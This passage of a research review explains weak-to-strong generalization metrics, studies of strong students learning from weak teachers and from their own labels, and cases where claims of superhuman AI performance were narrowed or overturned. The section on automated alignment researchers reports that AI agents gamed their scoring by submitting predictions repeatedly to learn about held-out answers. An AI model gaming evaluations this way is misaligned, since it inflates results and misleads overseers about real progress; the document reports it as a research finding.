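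2. They train a much larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score, called the ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with perfect teaching.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from the teacher to the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

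Readers of a paper that reports only PGR can't tell how far the student surpassed its teacher. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. Scores of 60, 61 and 62 also give a PGR of 0.5. The student makes a quarter fewer mistakes than its teacher in the first case, but only one-fortieth fewer in the second. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the second result could easily be luck.

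A student with a PGR of 1 does only as well as a copy of it trained on true labels, and that copy may still make many mistakes.

### The results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every pairing.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
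|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers, which raised PGR to nearly 0.8 for the largest student with the smallest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Having each model teach a slightly larger one |
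| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. It helped most when the student was far larger than the teacher, and slightly reduced the performance of smaller students. None of the methods worked well on all three kinds of task.

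The "true labels" also differ in quality. They are the best moves in the chess puzzles but people's preferences in the chatbot task, so the chatbot test could never show that a student judged better than the raters. The chatbot task had the weakest results, and it is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets hard enough to show a difference between them. The confidence reward did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant. The basic effect therefore seems reliable, but how well the methods for increasing it work depends on the task and the size of the models.

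### How the researchers know who won

Suppose a teacher is right on 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the student gives a different answer on 200 of them. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 200. If the student is right on 150, it scores $600+150-50=700$. If the teacher is right on 150, the student scores $600+50-150=500$. Someone who has only the two sets of answers sees 200 disagreements in both cases and can't tell whether the student is better or worse. Calculating even the teacher's score of 600 requires the true labels.

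Burns and colleagues used true labels only to study the problem, and they acknowledge that nobody will have them for tasks that people can't evaluate. But they used the labels while developing their methods as well as for the final scores, checking students against them many times. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

Even deciding when to stop training can depend on the true labels. A student that trains for too long starts to copy more of its teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against the true labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than using the teacher's labels to choose when to stop. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a usable method, but the difference shows how much PGR a developer could lose without true labels.

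EleutherAI reached the same conclusion after its own experiments. Even if a student happens to learn the right lesson, someone has to verify that it did, which requires a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### What the student already knew

If the student copied its teacher perfectly, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. In practice, students train on limited data and copy only some of their teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

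Burns and colleagues attribute this to what the student learned in pretraining. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of text in which people praise and criticise films, so a few labels may be enough to show it that the task is to judge whether a review is positive. A small teacher can convey that even if many of its labels are wrong. The student then uses its own, greater ability to judge the reviews. Researchers call this elicitation, because the training brings out an ability the student already has. Removing random errors, as Goldberg's equations did, can add to the gain.

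Some students are already far ahead of their teachers when training begins. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports students' scores before any training on the task. The scores here are averages over five multiple-choice tests for two of those students, and the last three rows are calculated from the scores above them.

| | Qwen3-14B | OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy (%) | 52.6 | 43.1 |
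| Student before training (%) | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels (%) | 86.0 | 74.7 |
| Student trained on true labels (%) | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| PGR before training | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| PGR after training | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 0.87 | 0.12 |

The OLMo student has a PGR of 0.83, but it would have had 0.81 without learning anything, and the teacher's labels raised its accuracy by less than one point. PGR counts everything the student knew beforehand. The last row measures progress from the student's own starting point, so it is a better guide to how much the teaching helped. A study of weak-to-strong generalization should therefore report the student's score before training along with PGR.

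Uzunoğlu and colleagues also improved the teaching by filtering the teacher's labels. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label was right, then kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. Across eight combinations of teacher and student on the multiple-choice tests, training on these labels worked about as well as training on true labels in five, significantly better in one, and worse in two. The network also needed true labels to learn from, but they could come from a different test than the student's. It became less reliable when the kind of question changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Known answers to related questions can therefore substitute for some missing answers, provided that the teacher's mistakes look similar on both sets of questions.

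### What the teacher adds

Some students start out less accurate than their teachers and still overtake them, so a head start alone doesn't explain the result. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of teachers and students on 15 of the language tasks. The students averaged 75.1 percent accuracy before learning from the teachers' labels and 82.5 percent afterward, compared with 79.2 percent for the teachers. The ceiling was 86.3 percent, so these averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

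Their explanation is that the teacher and the student know different things. To test it, they measured how similar two models are, using the formula

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 percent, $\kappa$ is 16/32, or 0.5. (The full measure also takes account of how confident the models are.)

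Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between student and teacher. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

Goel and colleagues then compared the student with its teacher and with the ceiling model, the copy trained on true labels. Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time. The student can't have taken those answers from the teacher, so they must come from its own knowledge. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the teacher. Some of the 42.2 percent may be chance, because two copies of a model trained on different labels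 will make somewhat different mistakes. To measure how much, researchers could train a second ceiling model on a different set of true labels and count how many of the first one's mistakes it avoids.

A student that correctly answered every question either model gets right would score about 89 percent, which is higher than the usual ceiling, so its PGR would be above 1.

The same study, in which Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models, found that the mistakes of stronger models overlap more, even between models from different developers. If the trend continues, training strong models on one another's labels will improve them less, and agreement between them will be weaker evidence that they are right.

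### Does the student need pretraining?

Theorists disagree about whether the student needs a head start at all. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that pretraining is essential for language models. In their mathematical model, the task is so hard that a large network starting from random settings can't learn it even from true labels. Pretraining puts the network close enough to the answer for imperfect labels to pull it closer. Leaving out a term that becomes negligible in large models, the student's expected squared distance from the truth after $T$ training steps is at most

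$$c^{T}D_0+(1-c^{T})\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is slightly less than 1. $D_0$ limits how far from the truth the student starts, $\delta$ is the size of each step, $G$ reflects random noise in the training, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the truth. The teacher's systematic bias is at most $\phi$. As training goes on, the first part of the formula fades and the part in brackets takes over. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise, but $2\phi^2/\mu^2$ stays the same however long the student trains. Only a less biased teacher, or a stronger pull toward the truth, makes it smaller.

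The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a student must stop improving there. In the simulations, though, well-prepared students improved quickly, passed the teacher and then leveled off. With much more training, they slowly fell back toward the teacher's level.

Yao and colleagues also tested the theory on real models, using 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of one language model and 317 from another. Students built on the earliest checkpoints did not beat their teachers, but students built on later ones did, by a margin that grew and then leveled off. This supports the theory, but they trained only a final layer on top of each checkpoint, so a student whose pretraining had barely begun had little chance of beating its teacher.

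Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its teacher without such an advantage. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student outperforms the teacher if the number of examples the teacher labels falls within a certain range.

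Suppose the teacher's squared error is 10 and consists entirely of noise. A student that sees a moderate number of the teacher's labels might avoid copying 60 percent of that noise, which leaves an error of 4, but miss part of the real pattern, which adds an error of 3. Its total error is then 7, so it beats the teacher. With too few labels it would miss most of the pattern, and with far more it would copy nearly all the noise and its error would be close to 10. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large 2025 study of language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage, as their theory would predict.

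*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an earlier paper, is consistent with both explanations. Moniri and Hassani (2025) show that a student can correct a teacher that has overfitted its training data, but not if the teacher's training already limited overfitting enough. They also describe a task with an easy part and a hard part, where the student learns the easy part from its teacher and retains what it learned about the hard part in pretraining.

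The two sides mostly describe different problems. Yao and colleagues accept that a student can surpass its teacher without pretraining in some settings, and Zeinalpour and Najafi call the work on pretraining complementary to theirs. For language models, pretraining is probably the larger cause of the student's advantage, since many students already beat their teachers before learning from them. The distinction matters for human teachers because removing their random errors doesn't correct a misconception that most of them share, while pretraining could.

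### AI agents look for a better method

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can find better ways to teach a strong student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

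Nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each started with a different vague hint, such as a suggestion to reweight the data. They ran their own experiments and shared results in a forum. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because they spent perhaps 110 working hours adjusting existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The result still shows that agents can make fast progress on a problem when a computer can score every attempt.

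The methods transferred only partly to other data. Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports how the two best methods performed on tasks the agents had not used to develop them.

| PGR | Chat preferences | Checking maths answers | Checking computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | – | 0.75 | Made the student worse |

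The best method scored 0.47 on code, still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The researchers kept the methods the same but adjusted their settings for the new tasks, so a developer who couldn't check the results might do worse.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods in its production training system, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full study describes it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The researchers tried only one idea, and they suspect that their way of reading the large model's preferences was too simple. For now, there is no good evidence that the agents' methods work on models of that size.

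The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers predicted. They never saw the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score each time. Each score reveals a little about the answers, so data used this way are no longer held out. The figures of 0.94 and 0.47 are therefore better evidence about the best method than the 0.97. A final test should use new data that neither the agents nor the researchers have used for tuning.

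The agents searched for a way to train a model without true labels, but they used true labels to score every attempt. If the teachers were people and nobody could do the task better than they could, the agents would have no scores to guide their search.

### Training without a teacher's labels

Another approach leaves the teacher out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. The method looks for a set of labels that fit together, and gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

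$$U(D)=\alpha P(D)-I(D).$$

$P(D)$ measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The model then learns from the finished labels.

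A model trained this way, without any labels for the task, checked maths solutions with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for one trained on true labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the accuracies were 90.9 and 92.0 percent.

The claim to have beaten human supervision rests partly on a third test, called Alpaca, in which the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The model scored 68.0 percent when trained on its own labels and 65.5 percent when trained on human labels. But the correct answers were set by the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The result therefore shows that training on the model's own labels made it better at predicting a small group's opinion than training on individuals' labels did, not that it judged answers better than people do. With 933 test questions, each score has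 a margin of error of about three points.

The boldest claim, from Wen and colleagues, became weaker in a later version of their paper. The first version reported that an assistant trained without human labels won 60 percent of comparisons against one trained with them. In the revised version, which used a newer model, the two assistants were about equal on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. In both versions another AI model scored the assistants, so the scores can reflect that model's mistakes.

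The model could label its own data because it had already learned from people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that the labelling step uses no labels, but the process as a whole still gets its supervision from pretraining. Wen and colleagues showed the limit of this with a deliberately impossible task, in which the correct choice between two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". Nothing in what the model had learned about good poetry suggested that rule, and the model did no better than guessing.

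*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a later study, used the same method to predict the opinions of different groups of people. It reports that the model's own labels worked as well as true ones on all four datasets. On one of them, a survey of opinions around the world, the method greatly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, did not significantly improve them for Nigeria or Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

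Labels can be consistent with one another and still track the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on harder data. When they asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. When they mixed maths problems with political opinions, one method marked all the liberal opinions as correct. No method handled all the difficulties reliably. They didn't test the full search by Wen and colleagues, but they did test a substitute that needs less computation and often produces labels of similar accuracy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the full paper, concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because their datasets were too tidy. It also warns that a failure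 can go unnoticed without true labels.

### When the teachers are people

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and one with human teachers, and both could make their results look too good. The first is that their student models were trained on text written by people, many of whom could do the tasks well, so a student could recall human-level answers that its small teacher lacked. The training text of a system meant to surpass people may contain no better-than-human answers, so the system's ability could be harder to bring out.

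"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes one experiment that partly tests whether a student can use abilities it never saw anyone demonstrate. AlexNet, an old image classifier, taught a network that had previously learned from images without labels. The student did much better than its teacher, which shows that it could use such abilities, though people are already good at recognising objects in pictures.

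The second difference is how easily the student can copy the teacher's mistakes. A language model gets little practice at imitating a smaller model's odd errors, but its training data contains billions of sentences written by people, including their misconceptions. When people are its teachers, it may predict what they would say and learn to give that as its answer. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students did better when the teacher's mistakes were harder to imitate, so human mistakes could well lead to worse results.

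One proposed test is to have schoolchildren aged about eight label data for a strong model. Adults know the right answers, so they could see whether the model corrected the children's mistakes or learned them.

Wen and colleagues came fairly close to such a test in their work on training without labels. They showed a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had said about themselves, so they didn't depend on annotators' judgment. Five people were right 60 percent of the time on 100 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model reached 80 percent after labelling its own examples, about the same as with true labels.

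The model clearly outperformed those five people, but they had not taught it. When the researchers instead gave it 48 examples labelled by people, only 53.8 percent of them correctly, it did worse than with its own labels. This suggests that poor human labels can make a model perform worse than it would without them, at least when it sees so few examples.

Goldberg's equations and the chess models trained on weak players' games had human teachers but no pretraining on other material. Their success doesn't show whether a pretrained language model would reject a mistake that most of its teachers make.

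## How often have claims of surpassing humans been revised?

Nobody seems to have counted how many claims of surpassing humans were later revised. Reviews of medical AI count the studies with weak methods but not the claims that later failed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems, but it measures how far those systems trailed the best available at the time. To get a rate, researchers would have to list claims in advance, such as those in every paper from one year with "superhuman" in its abstract, and re-examine all of them or a random sample.

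Famous cases can't show how often claims of surpassing humans have been revised, because doubtful claims are more likely to be rechecked. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Sceptics recheck the half of the wrong claims that look odd and 5 percent of the sound ones. They find a fault in 50 of their 95 rechecks, or 53 percent, although only 10 percent of all the claims were wrong. Famous cases can still show how such claims go wrong, and four of them are unusually well documented.

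### ImageNet and the one-person baseline

In 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* the first system to beat people at ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They gave their neural networks' error rate as 4.94 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for humans. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among five guesses.

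The human figure came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes two annotators who practised on some images and then labelled others at about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had these error rates on the same images.

| | Practice images | Test images | Annotator's error (%) | GoogLeNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
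| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0 | 5.8 |

Measured against the second annotator, machines had surpassed humans a year earlier. But nearly half of that annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list, which has little to do with visual ability. The first annotator's figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, seven times the networks' lead.

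ImageNet's labels were also too unreliable to confirm such a small lead. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that at least 6 percent of the labels in its validation set are wrong. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still failed on everyday objects that people recognize easily.

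Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a better comparison of people and programs. Five of them studied the categories, using a labelling guide they wrote, and each labelled 2,000 images. The old scoring allowed five guesses, so a program could name all five of ImageNet's kinds of turtle without telling them apart. Their scoring allowed one guess but accepted any category in the picture, since about a fifth of the images had more than one right answer.

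All five people outscored the systems of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points. They scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent, and the best system available in 2020 scored 95.5 percent. Half of the images came from a newer collection that other researchers had built the same way as the original. On those images, the best system's score fell to 89.6 percent, while no person's score changed by more than a point.

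The people tested had also written the guide and helped decide which answers were correct, so a misreading they all shared would have counted as right. Two of the five had not seen the test images before, and both still beat the best system, though one only narrowly. This makes memory an unlikely explanation for the result, but it doesn't rule out shared misreadings.

The claim seems to have become true by 2022. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one leading model made on 20,000 images. In 298 cases, the model was right, the picture was unclear or the answer key was wrong. After a similar review, a second model scored 98.6 percent on 1,000 of the images that Shankar and colleagues had labelled. The best of the five human labellers scored 97.4 percent. On images of objects rather than animals and other organisms,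 that person still scored slightly higher than the model, at 99.0 percent to 98.8.

A lead of 12 images in 1,000 is small, and the reviewers rechecked the models' mistakes but not the person's, which favoured the models. About 40 percent of the first model's remaining mistakes would also look obviously wrong to someone who knew the categories. But image models have improved a good deal since then, so there is little reason to doubt the claim about ImageNet today.

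### Speech recognition and how hard people try

In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had reached "human parity" on telephone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used two sets of recordings. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives chat. The usual score is the word error rate,

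$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$ counts wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ added words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference transcript.

The human baseline was a fair measure of routine professional work. A commercial transcription company received the recordings as part of an ordinary batch, without being told why. One transcriber typed each recording and a second corrected it.

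IBM tried to verify the claim a few months later. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), it hired three transcribers with good records, who listened to each recording three or four times. A fourth transcriber then checked their work.

| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
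| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| IBM's three transcribers | 5.1 to 5.6 | 6.8 to 7.8 |

All three of IBM's transcribers beat Microsoft's system on both test sets, by a wide margin on CallHome. IBM was competing with Microsoft, but its figures also put its own best system behind its best transcriber. Saon and colleagues add that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, so the systems had already learned how most of them talk.

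Microsoft's next system had a 5.1 percent word error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort. This is a sensible reading of the dispute, and it means "human parity" has no fixed meaning unless the claim specifies how carefully the humans worked.

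Xiong and colleagues also conclude in the 2016 paper that the system was far more accurate than its own training data. Most of its training transcripts came from a quick method, and they cite an error rate of 9.6 percent for quick transcripts of similar recordings. But that figure measures how much transcribers differed from one another. If two people make independent mistakes and differ on 9.6 percent of words, each is wrong on about 5 percent, which is no worse than the system's error rate.

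Machines later outperformed human transcribers on Switchboard. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and changed scoring rules that, for example, counted some errors in contractions twice. The error rate of IBM's research system fell to 2.3 percent, from the 4.3 percent IBM had published. The two best commercial human transcription services scored 4.3 and 4.8 percent.

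Part of that difference is stylistic, because people tend to leave out stutters and other words that add little meaning. The lead shrinks when omissions are ignored, with 98.1 percent of transcribed words correct against 97.5 percent. IBM's system also received the recordings already cut into utterances, while the human services did not. On the other hand, the linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but not the machines', which may have favored the services.

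*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports an error rate of 10.0 percent on the harder CallHome recordings for an IBM system trained on a smaller set of recordings, well above the 6.8 percent of IBM's best human transcriber. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that a machine's transcripts of American radio differed from a person's on 5.14 percent of words, while two people's transcripts differed on 2.57 percent. The study used one transcription system, not necessarily the best available, but it shows that surpassing people on Switchboard doesn't mean surpassing them on every kind of speech.

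### Translation, one sentence at a time

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters scored individual sentences from the machine and from professional translators. The scores were not significantly different, but that doesn't prove the translations were equally good.

Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators which of two English versions better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. Some translators saw single sentences and others saw whole articles.

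| Preferred version (%) | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 50 | 37 |
| Human | 41 | 52 |
| No preference | 9 | 11 |

The machine's lead on single sentences could have been due to chance, but the preference for human translations of whole articles was statistically significant. If a machine translates a company's name three different ways, each sentence can look fine on its own.

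Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test had originally been written in English and then translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the machine was translating these sentences back into their original language. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than other raters did.

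In 2020, Toral rechecked three translation directions in which a 2019 competition had suggested human parity or better. With professional raters and more context, only the claim of parity from English to German held up. Today's language models translate much better than the 2018 system that was claimed to match humans on Chinese news, and may well have reached parity there by now. Confirming this would require professional raters to judge translations of whole articles originally written in Chinese.

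### GPT-4 and the other people in the exam hall

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of about 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in much of the United States take to become lawyers. OpenAI said this placed GPT-4 in the top 10 percent of test takers. Eric Martínez found in a 2024 paper that this ranking depended on which test takers were counted.

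| Compared with | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who sat the exam in February | about 90th | – |
| People who sat it in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so February test-takers score lower on average. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the essays had been graded. The revision changed the claim that GPT-4 did better than nine out of ten aspiring lawyers, but there was little doubt that it could pass, because 298 is comfortably above the passing score.

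Current models are far stronger, and one would probably reach the 90th percentile against the July group too, but that wouldn't make it a better lawyer than 90 percent of that group. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that exam scores are informative about people because those who do well usually have other abilities that legal work requires. A model can score well without having those abilities.

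### How human baselines go wrong

Similar problems affect benchmarks that thousands of researchers use. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered with a phrase from the passage. For the original version, its creators collected at least three people's answers to each question and scored one as the human attempt against the others. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, the best systems beat this human baseline by 8.3 points on exact matches.

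Exact-match scoring marks a person wrong for highlighting "in March 1917" when the others highlighted "March 1917". A system trained on thousands of such answers can learn how much of a phrase people usually highlight, so some of its lead may come from matching their habits better. The workers were also advised to answer five questions in two minutes.

SuperGLUE combines ten language tasks, and the best systems outscored people on six. On most of these tasks, the systems took the whole test while people answered only a sample of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test. Their score of 89.0 percent therefore has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the best system's score of 92.4 percent falls within it. The workers' reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across tasks, and those who were poorly paid may not have tried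 very hard.

Some of the reference answers were wrong too. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer listed as correct is that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader loses a mark on this question, but a system can still match the listed answer by picking up an accidental pattern in the data.

*AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a response to a 2024 headline in Nature, describes a skin cancer classifier that relied partly on whether a ruler appeared in the photograph, because doctors more often put one next to malignant tumours. Its score on similar photographs would overstate how well it recognised cancer.

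The human score can also change meaning from one version of a benchmark to the next. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The leaderboard for the first version listed a human score of 98 percent, which one person had achieved. A separate study of 1,729 online workers found an average score of 64 percent on a public set of the puzzles.

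For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the leaderboard lists 100 percent for a "human panel". This score means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved it, or part of it. No individual is known to have scored 100 percent. A chart in the organisers' technical report implies that people solved only about half of the puzzles they attempted in the set used to rank AI systems. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored about 85 percent, well above the average person and below the panel. It is unknown whether it beat the best person, because each tester tried only a small fraction of the puzzles.

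The difference between an average and a panel also matters for FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. In 2025, Epoch AI described a contest at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, had four and a half hours to solve 23 of the problems. They could use the internet but not AI.

| | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19 |
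| OpenAI's o4-mini | 22 |
| Best team | about 26 |
| At least one of the eight teams | about 35 |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem, lost to the best team, and solved no problem that every team had missed. But the combined human score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model one, so it would be fairer to give the model eight as well. The time limit may also have hurt the people more, since the model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

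Epoch AI also tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. Its adjustment raised the human range to 30 to 52 percent. The same adjustment predicted 37 percent for o4-mini, which had scored 19 percent. If the human figures are inflated by the same proportion, the true range is closer to 15 to 27 percent.

Models have since far exceeded all of these figures. The best score on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that was not part of the contest, was about 5 percent in July 2025 and many times higher by late 2026. It seems very unlikely that any one mathematician could match the latest models across so many fields. But this doesn't show that the models are better than the best specialist on each problem, because the problems came from mathematicians who had worked out the answers themselves.

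In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found that existing methods were not rigorous enough, or not documented well enough, to support reliable comparisons. They published a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines, recommending that researchers say which group of people the baseline represents, test enough of them, give people and systems the same questions under comparable conditions, and report the uncertainty. The 5.1 percent error rate on ImageNet would not have met these standards because it came from only one person, the first annotator.

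### Fifteen claims and what became of them

The table lists these cases alongside claims from games, recorded decisions, medicine, forecasting and weak-to-strong training. "Narrowed" means a smaller claim survived, and "overturned" means the original claim failed a better test.

| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats the best Go players | Upheld | The rules decided who won |
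| AlphaStar beats top StarCraft players | Narrowed | Unequal controls, and some players still rated higher |
| Cicero negotiates and wins at Diplomacy | Narrowed | It won through strategy more than persuasion |
| Agent57 is superhuman at Atari games | Narrowed | The human baseline had about two hours' practice |
| The AI Clinician treats sepsis better than doctors | Narrowed to a case for a trial | Old records can't show what other doses would have done |
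| CheXNet detects pneumonia better than radiologists | Narrowed | The test measured agreement |
| MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as doctors | Narrowed | The doctors couldn't look anything up |
| o1 is superhuman at medical reasoning | Narrowed | Few doctors, and mixed results |
| FiveThirtyNine forecasts as well as human crowds | Overturned | It did worse on new questions |
| AI agents' method recovers nearly the whole gap to true labels | Narrowed | No clear gain in Anthropic's production test |
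| Networks beat people at ImageNet | Overturned, later made true | One-person baseline and lenient scoring |
| Machines match people at transcribing calls | Overturned, later made true on Switchboard | More careful transcribers did better |
| Machines match people at Chinese–English translation | Overturned | Isolated sentences and unsuitable test material |
| GPT-4 is in the top 10 percent on the bar exam | Narrowed | The comparison group included many who had failed before |
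| Systems beat people on SQuAD and SuperGLUE | Narrowed | Weak human baselines and different test samples |

Ten of the 15 claims were narrowed and four were overturned, but most of the list consists of well-known disputes, so these proportions don't show how often claims in general are revised. In eight of the 14 revised cases, the main problem was which people the system was compared with, or the conditions they worked under. The system's own score usually held up. Readers of a new claim of superhuman performance should therefore check the human baseline first.

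Correcting the reference answers, by contrast, sometimes raised the machines' scores. Corrections by Vasudevan and colleagues reduced one model's apparent mistakes on ImageNet by 44 percent, and corrections by Faria and colleagues nearly halved the measured error rate of IBM's speech system.

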